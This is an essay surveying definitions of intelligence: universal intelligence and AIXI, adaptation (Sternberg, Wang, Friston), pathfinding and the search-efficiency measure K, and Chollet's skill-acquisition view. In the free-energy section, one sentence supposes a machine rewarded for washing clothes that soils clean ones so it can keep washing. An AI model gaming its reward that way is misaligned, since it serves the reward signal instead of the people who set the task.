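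Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of machine can matter. They construct a machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to the minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Under this weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

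AIXI can go wrong if we build it with an unsuitable machine. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and give great weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then gives no reward ever again. AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that doing so would not end its rewards. For example, it could get stuck with a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.

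It is hard to exclude such contrived machines without a clear test of what makes a machine natural, though Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are not. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but we would have to choose the standard, and the requirement might not exclude the bad machines. A bad machine that makes AIXI follow the policy whenever it expects a reward above one thousandth can run the standard machine's programs with a translator of only about 10 bits. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. Another proposal was to find the machines that other machines can simulate most easily, but the calculation turned out to have no solution.

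Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality is defined without the weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it across all computable environments, because for each policy we can construct environments that reward it and punish its rivals. They conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective without a natural reference machine.

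This seems right as a criticism of Υ as an absolute scale. It is less damaging to the informal idea of breadth, because we can still compare agents once we agree on a machine, as long as we admit that the choice is ours. Any test with a limited set of tasks requires a similar choice.

### Computing cost and how an agent succeeds

Universal intelligence also ignores how much computation an agent uses, whereas Yudkowsky proposed dividing performance by the resources used. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits either unnecessary or wrong in a definition of intelligence. If the limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them. If somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much computation. Similarly, if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call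 it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it doesn't address how long an agent takes to act. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so a deadline can only be a number of turns.

The measure does penalise agents that need many turns to learn. Trying every action in the environment therefore lowers an agent's score, but an equally exhaustive calculation between two actions does not. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure of complexity that takes running time into account, but this would count the running time of the program that describes the environment, not the time the agent takes to think.

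Critics also object that the measure depends only on an agent's performance and not on how the agent achieved it. Legg and Hutter agree that a single success can be misleading. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He hands over the note for every yes and keeps it for every no. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging over many environments reduces the effect of such luck.

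Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't answer the philosopher John Searle's argument that a system could give all the right replies without understanding anything. They respond that if understanding improves performance in some environment, their measure already reflects it, and if it never does, it makes no practical difference. They say the same about consciousness, and would even count a gigantic lookup table as intelligent if it performed well enough.

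This view is consistent, and reasonable for engineers who want to know what a machine can do. But anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers will think it avoids the question. The AI researcher François Chollet later objected that skill alone doesn't show how much prior knowledge and practice went into it.

### Whether maximal breadth is still optimisation

Requiring breadth gives Deep Blue a low score, but it may not distinguish intelligence from optimisation. Universal intelligence equals expected reward in one mixed environment, so an agent with a high score is doing well at a single very large task. AIXI compares possible courses of action and takes the one that ranks highest. Hutter does not see this as a problem, and holds that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence, including creativity, learning and the use of language, can be formulated as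 maximising some numerical score.

This task still differs in an important way from an ordinary optimisation problem. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the rules of chess, but an agent in the mixed environment has to work out the rules from what happens to it. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Doing well in many unknown environments therefore requires an agent to adjust its behaviour to the evidence, which Deep Blue didn't have to do to win at chess.

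A defender of the definition can say that intelligence is optimisation by an agent that doesn't know in advance what problem it faces. This is narrower than optimisation in general, and it explains why we think more highly of Kasparov than of Deep Blue. But on this view both optimise, and they differ in how much they can optimise without help. Someone who believes that intelligence is a different kind of process would have to look at how an agent gets its results, which this measure deliberately excludes.

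## Intelligence as adaptation

Adaptation is a change in a system that makes it fit its surroundings better, and many people regard it as the core of intelligence. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, the psychologist Sternberg (2019) finds the idea in almost every definition, sometimes in other words. Chen describes a survey in which experts judged nine definitions, and 56% agreed or strongly agreed with the most popular one, which was based on adaptation. But species, individuals and bodies adapt in different ways, and what counts as intelligent depends on which kind of adaptation we mean.

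### Three meanings of adaptation

Arctic foxes have thick fur because, over many generations, foxes with thicker fur survived the cold better and left more offspring, without any individual fox having to change. If intelligence is this kind of adaptation, it belongs to the species or to natural selection, and a fox does not show intelligence by being born with a thick coat.

People adapt to the same climate largely by learning. Sternberg reports that Yup'ik children in Alaska can drive a dog sled across scores of miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, and he thinks most of their teachers would die in the attempt. The children have to learn this skill. If intelligence is adaptation through learning, it belongs to the individual child, and the fox's coat is not an example of it.

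A body also adapts by regulating itself. When you get cold you shiver, and the heat from your muscles brings your temperature back towards 37 °C. You don't have to learn to do this. If self-regulation were enough for intelligence, every warm-blooded animal would be intelligent even while asleep, and a thermostat would seem to be intelligent too.

The World Book definition, "the ability to adapt to the environment", allows all three readings. The two best-developed definitions are each based on a different one.

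### Sternberg's adaptive intelligence

Sternberg uses "adaptive intelligence" to mean intelligence that serves biological adaptation, the process by which a species becomes fitted to its environment through natural selection. Thought and behaviour are adaptively intelligent if they help a species or its genes survive. He contrasts this with general intelligence, the broad mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, which he thinks has little to do with adaptation.

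Sternberg's main evidence is the harm that clever people do. Our species was clever enough to invent antibiotics but overuses them until they stop working. It also builds industries that pollute the air and weapons that could destroy humanity. One could reply that greed and short-sightedness explain this harm better than a lack of intelligence does. Sternberg answers that adaptive intelligence, by definition, requires behaviour that helps the species or its genes survive. This is consistent, but it is a decision about how to use a word, and we learn nothing new about polluters from it. Somebody who designs a terrible weapon still has to learn, plan and solve hard problems, and we need some name for that ability.

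The American Psychological Association's 1995 statement, which *Intelligence as a Developing Function* quotes, lists adapting effectively to the environment as one of several abilities, alongside understanding complex ideas, learning from experience and reasoning. This makes it easier to describe people who are good at some of these and bad at others.

IQ tests may also have more to do with adaptation than Sternberg allows. *Neuroenergetics and "General Intelligence"* accepts that each culture has its own idea of successful adaptation, but argues that much the same resources probably help people adapt anywhere. On this view, test scores are an acceptable estimate of how well people have adapted in cultures that rely on verbal and numerical skills, though they would not reliably predict who could cross the tundra.

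Sternberg defined intelligence in terms of individual adaptation before he gave priority to the species. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* quotes his earlier definition, "mental activity directed toward purposive adaptation to, selection and shaping of real-world environments", which concerned the environments relevant to a person's own life. In 2019 he called individual adaptation "biologically vacuous", because evolutionary biologists study adaptation in groups such as species.

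If we judge intelligence by the survival of the species, a person's intelligence can change after her death. Suppose a chemist invents a useful coolant, and fifty years after she dies, people discover that it is ruining the atmosphere. Their discovery would lower her adaptive intelligence, although nothing about her mind has changed. Sternberg seems to recognise this problem. He says that people who once blamed obesity mainly on fat instead of sugar may have been adaptively intelligent, if they were following the best evidence of their time. But that judges them by how they used their information, even though their belief was false and may have harmed them.

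### Wang's definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) builds this kind of judgement into his definition. He counts an information-processing system as intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition came first in the survey.

Knowledge is sufficient if the system already has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are sufficient if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. An intelligent system normally has to work without sufficient knowledge, sufficient resources, or both. Wang divides this requirement into three demands, and a nurse on a busy ward faces all of them.

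- The system is finite. The nurse can remember and do only so much, so she has to decide what deserves her attention.
- It works in real time. New patients arrive while she is treating others, and the right treatment may be worthless if it comes too late.
- It is open to unexpected tasks. A patient may have a condition she has never seen, and she still has to do something sensible.

"Insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. Wang makes this point against the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, whose theory of bounded rationality describes how people decide with limited information and time. A system could satisfy Simon's limits by accepting only tasks it can already handle, but Wang requires it to be open to other tasks too.

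The definition excludes any program that only runs a fixed algorithm. A sorting program is excluded because it applies the same procedure to every list, and the lookup table for noughts and crosses is excluded for the same reason. Deep Blue is a less clear case. It played against the clock and could not search the whole of chess, but it could not take on any other task. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers.

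AIXI doesn't meet Wang's definition either, because it has unlimited computing power and so never has to decide which possibilities to ignore. Legg and Hutter thought resource limits had no place in a definition of intelligence. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually admire someone for checking every possibility and picking the best. He says their definition is different from his, but doesn't call it wrong.

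One difficulty is that every computer program runs on algorithms, including Wang's own reasoning program, NARS. Wang answers that the individual steps in NARS are fixed, but the program combines them afresh for each problem, depending on its past experience and the time available. If you ask it the same question twice, it may take a different route and reach a different answer. This is a real difference from a sorting program, but it depends on the level of description, because the rules by which NARS combines its steps are also mostly fixed.

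Wang also restricts "adapt" to changes that happen within a single system's lifetime and depend on its past experience. This rules out the evolution of species, which some researchers regard as a kind of learning, because evolutionary changes arise regardless of experience and selection keeps some of them afterwards.

Adaptation in this sense is an attempt that need not succeed. A driver who has learned that a certain road is quiet at eight o'clock has adapted, even if she takes it on the morning it floods. Similarly, the chemist's intelligence no longer depends on what happened after she died. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, to bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. That seems reasonable, since a system that constantly adjusted its behaviour but never got better at anything would be a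 strange example of intelligence.

On this view, intelligence isn't always an advantage. In surroundings that hardly change, instinct is simpler and uses fewer resources, and in complete chaos neither instinct nor learning works. Learning from experience is an advantage only when surroundings change, but slowly enough for the past to be some guide to the future.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is the most general version of the adaptation view. It starts from the observation that anything that lasts must stay within a small range of the conditions it could be in. A living fish is nearly always in water, and a living person's temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C. Friston calls a sensory state surprising if it is improbable for that kind of system, as being on dry land is for a fish. A system that persists therefore acts as if it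 were reducing the surprise of its sensory states, whether or not it feels or calculates anything.

Surprise is hard to calculate directly, because that would mean considering everything that might have caused a sensation. Free energy is a quantity that can never be lower than surprise and is easier to reduce. In bits, it is

F = −log₂ p(s) + D ≥ −log₂ p(s).

Here s is the sensory state and p(s) is its probability according to the system's model of the world, so −log₂ p(s) is the surprise. D measures how much the system's beliefs about what caused s differ from the beliefs its model justifies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

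Suppose a rabbit's model gives a three-quarters chance of only wind in the grass and a one-quarter chance of a fox. Wind makes the grass rustle one time in six, and a fox makes it rustle one time in two. The probability of a rustle is then 1/8 + 1/8, or 1/4, so hearing one carries 2 bits of surprise. Wind and fox are now equally likely. If the rabbit still believes the odds are three to one in favour of wind, D is about 0.19 and the free energy is about 2.19 bits. Updating its belief to even odds lowers the free energy to 2 bits. To reduce it further, the rabbit has to act, perhaps by going down its burrow, where its sensations are more typical of a safe rabbit.

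This one quantity can describe all three kinds of adaptation. Learning improves the model, shivering restores a typical temperature, and evolution can be thought of as supplying the expectations an animal is born with.

Chen raises the dark-room problem for a definition of intelligence as success in minimising surprise. Nothing unexpected happens in an empty dark room, so an intelligent creature should apparently go into one and stay there. He describes a similar risk that a machine rewarded for washing dirty clothes might soil clean ones so that it could keep washing.

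Defenders of the principle reply that what is surprising depends on the kind of creature. People usually eat, move around and meet other people, so being hungry and alone in the dark would soon become very surprising for a person. Chen mentions a related idea, that evolution led humans to leave dark rooms, but isn't sure whether it is right. The reply solves the problem but makes the principle easy to fit to any behaviour. Whether an animal leaves the room or stays, we can say it expected to do so. The principle predicts what the animal will do only if we have an independent way to find out what it expects.

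The principle may also fit anything that persists. A pebble on a beach stays hard and cool for thousands of years, which is what we would expect of a pebble. Requiring the system to do something to preserve itself would exclude the pebble but not a candle flame, which draws in the air and melts the wax it needs to keep burning. The principle could be true of pebbles, flames and people, and useful for explaining how brains work, without helping us decide which of them are intelligent.

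### Whether Wang's restriction is enough

The standard objection to defining intelligence as adaptation is that the definition would count bacteria as intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if we judged animals by their survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Chen adds viruses that can infect several species, tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure), and birds whose migration is partly genetically programmed. Not everyone would find it absurd to call a microbe intelligent. According to *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Alfred Binet, who helped create the first modern intelligence test, studied the behaviour of protozoa and concluded that these single-celled organisms were intelligent.

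Sternberg discusses cockroaches, which have existed for about 300 million years, as a problem for defining intelligence as adaptation. He responds by broadening adaptation to include changing the environment and finding or creating new ones, and says that humans are uniquely good at both. But bacteria added oxygen to the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, which changed the environment at least as much as anything people have done. To exclude bacteria, the definition would have to require that the change be deliberate, as the word "purposive" did in his earlier definition. Chen similarly tries counting only adaptations based on an individual's beliefs and desires, but finds that this makes the definition less exact and harder to test.

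Wang's restriction works better because it excludes abilities that aren't learned. A virus that can infect several species owes this to selection, and the tardigrade is born able to survive freezing. Migration counts only to the extent that birds improve it with experience. The restriction also answers another of Chen's complaints, that adaptation concerns the present environment and leaves out planning. Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations, so the complaint applies to shivering but not to adaptation in Wang's sense.

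Wang's definition excludes the virus because it requires a system to learn within its lifetime. The clause about insufficient knowledge and resources does little to exclude it. Wang says that every animal or group operates under these limits, so the clause cannot separate a bacterium from a person. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also includes limits on energy, time and memory in its definition, yet it allows the structure that makes a system intelligent to be "learned or evolved".

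The bacterium may meet even that requirement, because its behaviour depends on its past, though only on the last few seconds. As *E. coli* swims, it compares the concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and it adjusts its sensitivity to the level it has been experiencing. Wang could call this an instinct, because the way the bacterium adjusts never changes. But he accepts built-in rules for learning in NARS, so he would need to explain why the bacterium's rules are different. Or he could say that it has a tiny amount of intelligence, because he treats intelligence as a matter of degree. Researchers who study cells as problem-solvers would probably agree.

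So the restriction resolves the overbreadth objection for natural selection and for programs with a fixed ability. The objection remains for simple organisms, because we now have to decide how much a system must be able to learn, and from how much of its past, before we call it intelligent.

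## Intelligence as finding a path to a goal

Pathfinding is the ability to reach the same goal by a different route when something blocks the usual one. It is an old test of intelligence, and we can use it on simple organisms instead of asking how much they can learn. William James described it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if you cover its poles with a card, they press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo can change his path as much as he needs to reach a fixed goal, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and whether they reach the magnet depends on what is in the way.

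James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog, both at the bottom of a container of water. If you hold an upturned jar full of water over the bubbles, they rise into it and stay there, although they could escape by sinking a little to get past the rim. A frog under the same jar explores until it finds the rim, swims down under it and comes up for air. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them is the mark of a mind.

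Recent authors often credit James with the line "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." Fields and Levin (2022) use it as the epigraph to *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* and cite the *Principles*. But the line does not appear in the chapter about Romeo, where the closest wording is an exclamation about the frog: "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" Pezzulo and Levin (2026) more cautiously call the definition "attributed to William James" in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*.

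The line fairly paraphrases part of James's view, but it leaves out his idea that an intelligent agent's idea of the end helps to determine what it does before the end is reached. James also remarked that growth and digestion are useful to an animal, but that most people suppose they happen automatically. Growth is one of the main things that the developmental biologist Levin and his co-authors now describe as intelligent.

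James described a case between mechanical reaction and purposeful action. If you put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wipes the acid off. If you then amputate that foot, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Some physiologists argued that if the acid merely triggered a fixed movement, only the stump would have moved, so the spinal cord must be acting for a purpose. James reported this argument without endorsing it.

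### Search through a problem space

James did not explain how Romeo, or anyone else, finds the way round. The best-known account comes from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem-solving as a search through a problem space. On their account, you have a problem when you can recognise a solution but can't immediately produce one, and you solve it by generating possible solutions and testing them.

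Suppose you want to solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 18. You could try numbers at random until one works, or you could subtract 2x from both sides, subtract 3, and divide by 3 to get x = 5. Newell and Simon would call only the second method intelligent, because it uses the structure of the problem to decide what to do next.

Most problems offer many possible moves at each step. With ten options per step, there are a million sequences of six moves and a trillion sequences of twelve. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this exponential growth in search, so a large amount of search is not a sign of intelligence. They noted that the best chess players seldom examine more than a hundred branches of the tree of possible moves, while programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million and still played worse.

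Sometimes the best way to cut down a search is to describe the problem differently. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each covers two squares. Now cut off two diagonally opposite corners. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the two missing corners are the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining squares. Newell and Simon admitted that they knew little about how anyone finds such a description, and suggested that looking for one may itself be a search.

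They also recognised that intelligence in this sense requires a problem with some pattern, unlike the boxes and coins, and a searcher that can detect and use that pattern.

### From physical space to genes and bodies

Newell and Simon had people and computers in mind, but Fields and Levin think that cells and tissues also search problem spaces. They think we tend not to notice this because we look for intelligence in things that move around. They define a space as a collection of states with some measure of how similar the states are. Physical space is one example, and the possible patterns of gene activity in a cell are another. The possible states of the body's chemistry also form a space, and Fields and Levin describe an implanted insulin pump as a simple robot navigating it. The possible shapes of a body form a space too, which an embryo moves through as it grows.

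Some of the examples do resemble Romeo's wall, which suggests that this is more than a redescription of chemistry. When a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, jaws and other facial parts move to new positions. When researchers made tadpoles with scrambled faces, the parts took new paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and the tadpoles still became largely normal frogs. The parts therefore don't always move a set distance in a set direction.

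Pezzulo and Levin describe another example in newts, where eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule in cross-section. If researchers make the cells larger, fewer of them build a tubule of the same size. If the cells are enormous, a single cell bends round on itself and leaves a hole in the middle. This produces the usual structure by a different mechanism, the bending of one cell instead of cooperation between several.

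These experiments are good evidence that growth can reach the same end by different means, but they don't show how the tissues do it, or whether they consider alternatives in any sense. Fields and Levin accept that problem spaces depend partly on the observer who describes them. They treat a claim that some tissue is intelligent as an engineering claim, to be judged by how well it helps us predict and control the tissue. This resembles Yudkowsky's test for optimisers, and in both cases the answer may depend on what else the observer knows.

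### Measuring search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin turn this approach into a measure. They describe a problem space by five components,

P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩.

- S is the set of states, including the possible starting states and the goal states.
- O is the set of operators, or moves from one state to another, each with a cost.
- C is the set of constraints, which lists the moves that are physically impossible in each state.
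- E is the evaluation, which gives each state a score for how good or bad it is for the system.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account.

Newell and Simon defined the problem space mainly by its states and operators, and treated constraints, preferences and horizons as part of the search strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin include these three in the space because they think organisms often change them while solving a problem.

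They then compare the system with blind search in the same space. If τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching a goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the expected cost for the system, its search efficiency is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind/τ_agent).

A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional unit means a tenfold reduction in the resource used. That resource can be energy, though both worked examples use time.

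K corrects a weakness in Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which gave both lighting technicians the same score of 8 bits. If each attempt takes the same effort, the technician who flicked switches at random has a K of 0, because flicking switches at random is blind search. The other technician needs one attempt instead of an average of 256, and has a K of about 2.4.

K also adds across the stages of a task, but only if the reductions multiply. If one stage cuts a search a hundredfold and another cuts what is left a thousandfold, K is 2 + 3 = 5. K doesn't add for two separate errands done one after the other. If each takes 10 seconds instead of 1,000, together they take 20 seconds instead of 2,000, so K is still 2.

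### The amoeba

The first worked example is the slime-mould cell, a kind of amoeba, following its chemical signal. Its states are positions on a grid of about 500 patches of its surface. Roughly every 15 seconds, the cell makes a move by pushing out a projection about 3 micrometres long. The constraints are the strength and area of its membrane, and the evaluation is the energy it uses per unit of distance. The chemical takes about a third of a second to diffuse across the cell, so Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate a horizon of only one step, or 0.3 seconds.

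The calculation of K uses little of this. The food is 100 micrometres away, or about ten cell lengths. Cells that wander at random spread out at a measured rate of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives the time a wandering cell takes to reach the food, which is 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster, and K is between 2.2 and 2.3. Another common formula for random walks halves the wandering cell's time and gives a K of 1.9 to 2.0.

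The figure of 100 seconds looks too low. Even a cell that advanced by the full length of every projection, 3 micrometres every 15 seconds, would need 500 seconds to travel 100 micrometres. That would still be 30 to 40 times faster than chance, with a K of 1.5 to 1.6. The baseline is sensible because it comes from real cells with the same bodies.

### The flatworm

The second example has a far higher score but a much less certain baseline. Planarian flatworms can regrow their heads. Barium blocks the channels that nerve cells use to control the flow of potassium, and when researchers put flatworms in a barium solution, about 83% lost their heads within 72 hours. Worms that stayed in the solution began to regrow their heads after about 15 days, and by day 37 they had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. They lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so the change was not genetic.

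As far as anyone knows, flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild. The new heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 1.98% of the 138,026 the researchers examined. Chis-Ciure and Levin ask how long a worm would take to find a suitable change by chance.

They suppose tolerance requires changing ten of those 2,700 genes together. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells, and they suppose each tries a new combination when it divides, every 30 hours. Trying every combination once would take 5.6 × 10^22 rounds, or about 6 × 10^27 seconds, which is 1.9 × 10^20 years. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds. The ratio of the two times is about 2 × 10^21, so K is about 21.

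Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, partly because they made the blind search easier by restricting it to genes that respond to barium. If it had to choose from all 138,026, K would be about 38. But the choice of ten genes matters even more, and they don't derive that number from the experiment. Changing only that number gives the following results.

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
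| 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 44 |

If the worm had to change only two genes, blind search would take about 46 days, only slightly longer than the worm took. The calculation also effectively assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, K would fall from 21 to about 15.

Even if the figure of 21 were right, achieving it might not take much intelligence. In the blind search, a combination that is nearly right still counts as a failure. But if each of the ten changes helped a little by itself, the 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes in one round and, if they could share the results, keep the best change and repeat. Ten rounds would take less than 13 days. This worm is hypothetical, but it would beat the real one with a very simple method. A high K can therefore come from the structure of the problem as well as from a clever searcher. This matters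 for natural selection too.

Nobody knows how the real worm does it. Fields and Levin suggest that its cells may recognise the effects of barium as an instance of a problem that evolution has already equipped them to solve. Many things can disturb the voltage across a cell's membrane, and one response might work for most of them. If so, evolution did much of the searching long ago, and the worm's K is higher as a result. The lookup table for noughts and crosses would get a high score for the same reason. But recognising something new as a case of something familiar is often a sign of intelligence in people, and Fields and Levin count it as one here.

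Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the baseline. They give the example of a small brain circuit with 10,000 nerve cells and a million connections. A blind search could go through connection strengths, the firing rates of the cells, or sequences of electrical spikes, and K would be different in each case. They think an advantage of K is that it forces researchers to state such choices openly. It does, which is why we can check the flatworm calculation. But K's dependence on these choices also means we can't say that the flatworm is more intelligent than the amoeba just because 21 is more than 2. The two numbers come from different spaces, and Chis-Ciure and Levin constructed the baselines in different ways.

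### The dispute over cognition without brains

Some critics would reject the approach even with a perfect baseline, because they don't think efficient search amounts to cognition. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that cognition requires representations that are about something and can be wrong. They must also present that thing in one way rather than another, as when somebody thinks of Venus as the evening star without realising that it is also the morning star. On this view, researchers who say that cells learn or decide are using these words loosely.

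Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with another flatworm experiment. One-headed worms normally have a particular pattern of voltages in their bodies. Researchers changed this pattern with a drug, and the worms still looked normal, with one head. But when the researchers cut them, the middle pieces grew two heads, and did so again after later cuts. The pattern therefore stored what the worm would build if injured, not the current state of its body. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that growth can also go wrong because cells misread such patterns.

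This answers part of the objection well, because the voltage pattern seems to be about a future body and can differ from the present one. But a thermostat set to 20 °C in a cold room also stores a state that the room isn't in, and few people would say it thinks about warmth. The experiment also doesn't show that the tissue can represent the same body in two different ways, as Adams requires.

The debate about plants has followed similar lines. Ortin reports in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams has compared plants to garage doors, which respond to a signal without thought. *Are plants cognitive?*, a 2019 reply to Adams, cites evidence that plants anticipate, learn and remember, and argues that they are literally cognitive. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests asking which of the abilities we associate with cognition plants have, and to what extent, rather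 than whether plants are cognitive. That seems more productive, since a plant might have some kind of memory and still lack what Adams calls representation.

Carrie Figdor, also a philosopher, objects to the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Biologists identify traits partly by their evolutionary history and by the structures that carry them out. Saying that a flatworm's tissue and a mouse's brain both have memory because they do similar jobs ignores that history and those structures. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that these descriptions are hypotheses, and that researchers should keep them if they lead to new discoveries. They also point out that their models use measured properties of real cells, such as membrane tension and rates of division.

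The reply justifies using the vocabulary in the laboratory. If the idea of memory led researchers to the two-headed worms, it was useful. But a metaphor can also be useful, so this doesn't settle whether the tissue remembers in the same sense as a mouse does.

A third objection is about the evidence from experiments on associative learning, in which an organism learns that one event predicts another, as a dog learns that a bell means food. Loy and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that the results for single-celled organisms had clear limitations and that researchers had been unable to replicate some of them. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction. They add that there is no sharp line between simple learning and cognition, because the same nerve circuits can support both, which may be right but doesn't make the experiments more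 reliable.

K doesn't depend on these experiments, because an amoeba can follow a chemical signal without learning anything. The objection matters more if we define intelligence as Wang does, by adaptation within a lifetime. Under that definition, a single cell that can't learn isn't intelligent, however efficiently it finds food.

### Why a river is different

If a landslide blocks a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point, and may then reach the sea by a new channel. This looks like pathfinding, but hardly anyone would call a river intelligent.

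K doesn't exclude the river. Suppose a drop of water travels 100 kilometres to the sea in 100,000 steps of one metre. A drop that stepped in random directions would need roughly the square of that number, ten billion steps, to get as far. The river's K is therefore about 5, higher than the amoeba's. James's iron filings would also reach the magnet in fewer steps than a random walk. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as efficient search "despite unforeseen obstacles", but their formula doesn't require obstacles, and the amoeba model has none.

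They could reply that the blind search must obey the same constraints as the system. If those include gravity, the river's K falls towards zero, just as the ball in the valley scored zero bits. But we could also treat the chemistry that draws the amoeba towards the signal as a constraint, and then the amoeba's K would fall towards zero. So we have to decide what belongs to the agent before we can calculate its score.

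A better test is whether a system can move away from its goal in order to reach it. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin illustrates this with a dog that has to go round a fence, which temporarily takes it further from what it wants. James's frog does the same when it swims down to reach the air. Water never runs uphill so that it can run down the other side. Water that enters a basin stays there, like the bubbles under the jar, unless it rises high enough to spill over. This test supports the common view of rivers, but it isn't very demanding, because a robot vacuum cleaner that reverses in a random direction whenever it hits something will eventually get out of most corners.

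In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) says that natural physical systems don't set goals, choose between paths or correct their errors. This clearly describes what the river lacks, but Hochberg puts physical systems at the bottom of a single scale of intelligence. Fields and Levin also place things that just roll downhill on the same scale as minds, but they distinguish water from organisms by their levels of organisation. An organ can change the conditions around its cells so that each cell serves the organ's needs by doing what is easiest for itself. Nothing similar arranges the landscape so that the river reaches the sea. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that we can already recognise an organ's goals.

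The two-headed flatworms suggest that one way to recognise a pathfinder is to check whether changing a stored goal changes the result. When researchers changed a stored pattern in the worms, their tissues built a different body. The worm resembles Flint's robot in this respect, while a river is more like his ball, because redirecting it requires digging a new channel. A thermostat also has a goal that we can change, but it has only one way to reach it. Growing tissues have an adjustable goal and, as the newts show, several ways to reach it, so they have a better claim to be pathfinders than either the river or the thermostat.

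An animal can switch between several means without having invented any of them. The headless frog may use its left foot because its spinal cord contains a second reflex that takes over when the first one fails. Evolution could have supplied both reflexes, just as the author of a lookup table can write a second answer beside the first. The frog would still pass James's test, because its behaviour would show it changing its means to reach the same end. Romeo impresses us because he may never have seen this wall before, and nobody has given him a way over it.

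## Intelligence as abstraction and transfer to new situations

Another definition, suggested by the example of Romeo's wall, is that a system shows intelligence when it copes with a situation that neither it nor its makers prepared for. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the psychologist Jean Piaget described intelligence as the "sophisticated groping" we do when we don't know what to do, and the neurobiologist Horace Barlow described it as making a guess that discovers some new underlying order.

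If your car won't start, turning the key again and again is a not very sophisticated form of groping. Noticing that the car fails only on damp mornings is the kind of guess Barlow meant. But neither description lets us compare two guessers or tell a clever guess from a lucky one.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and proposes measuring that efficiency by how much information the system needs to acquire them.

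### Why skill is not enough

Chollet thinks we are right to conclude that someone who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. A good player must have learned the game, using abilities that would also have served to learn other things. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a machine, which may have reached its skill differently. Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" skill for a system that can hardly learn.

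One way to give a system skill without intelligence is to build in the answers. A prior is what a system knows or assumes about a task before it has any experience of the task, and Deep Blue's chess knowledge consisted almost entirely of priors. An engineer can also solve a puzzle from an intelligence test and write a program that contains the solution. The program will pass the test, but Chollet says it is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

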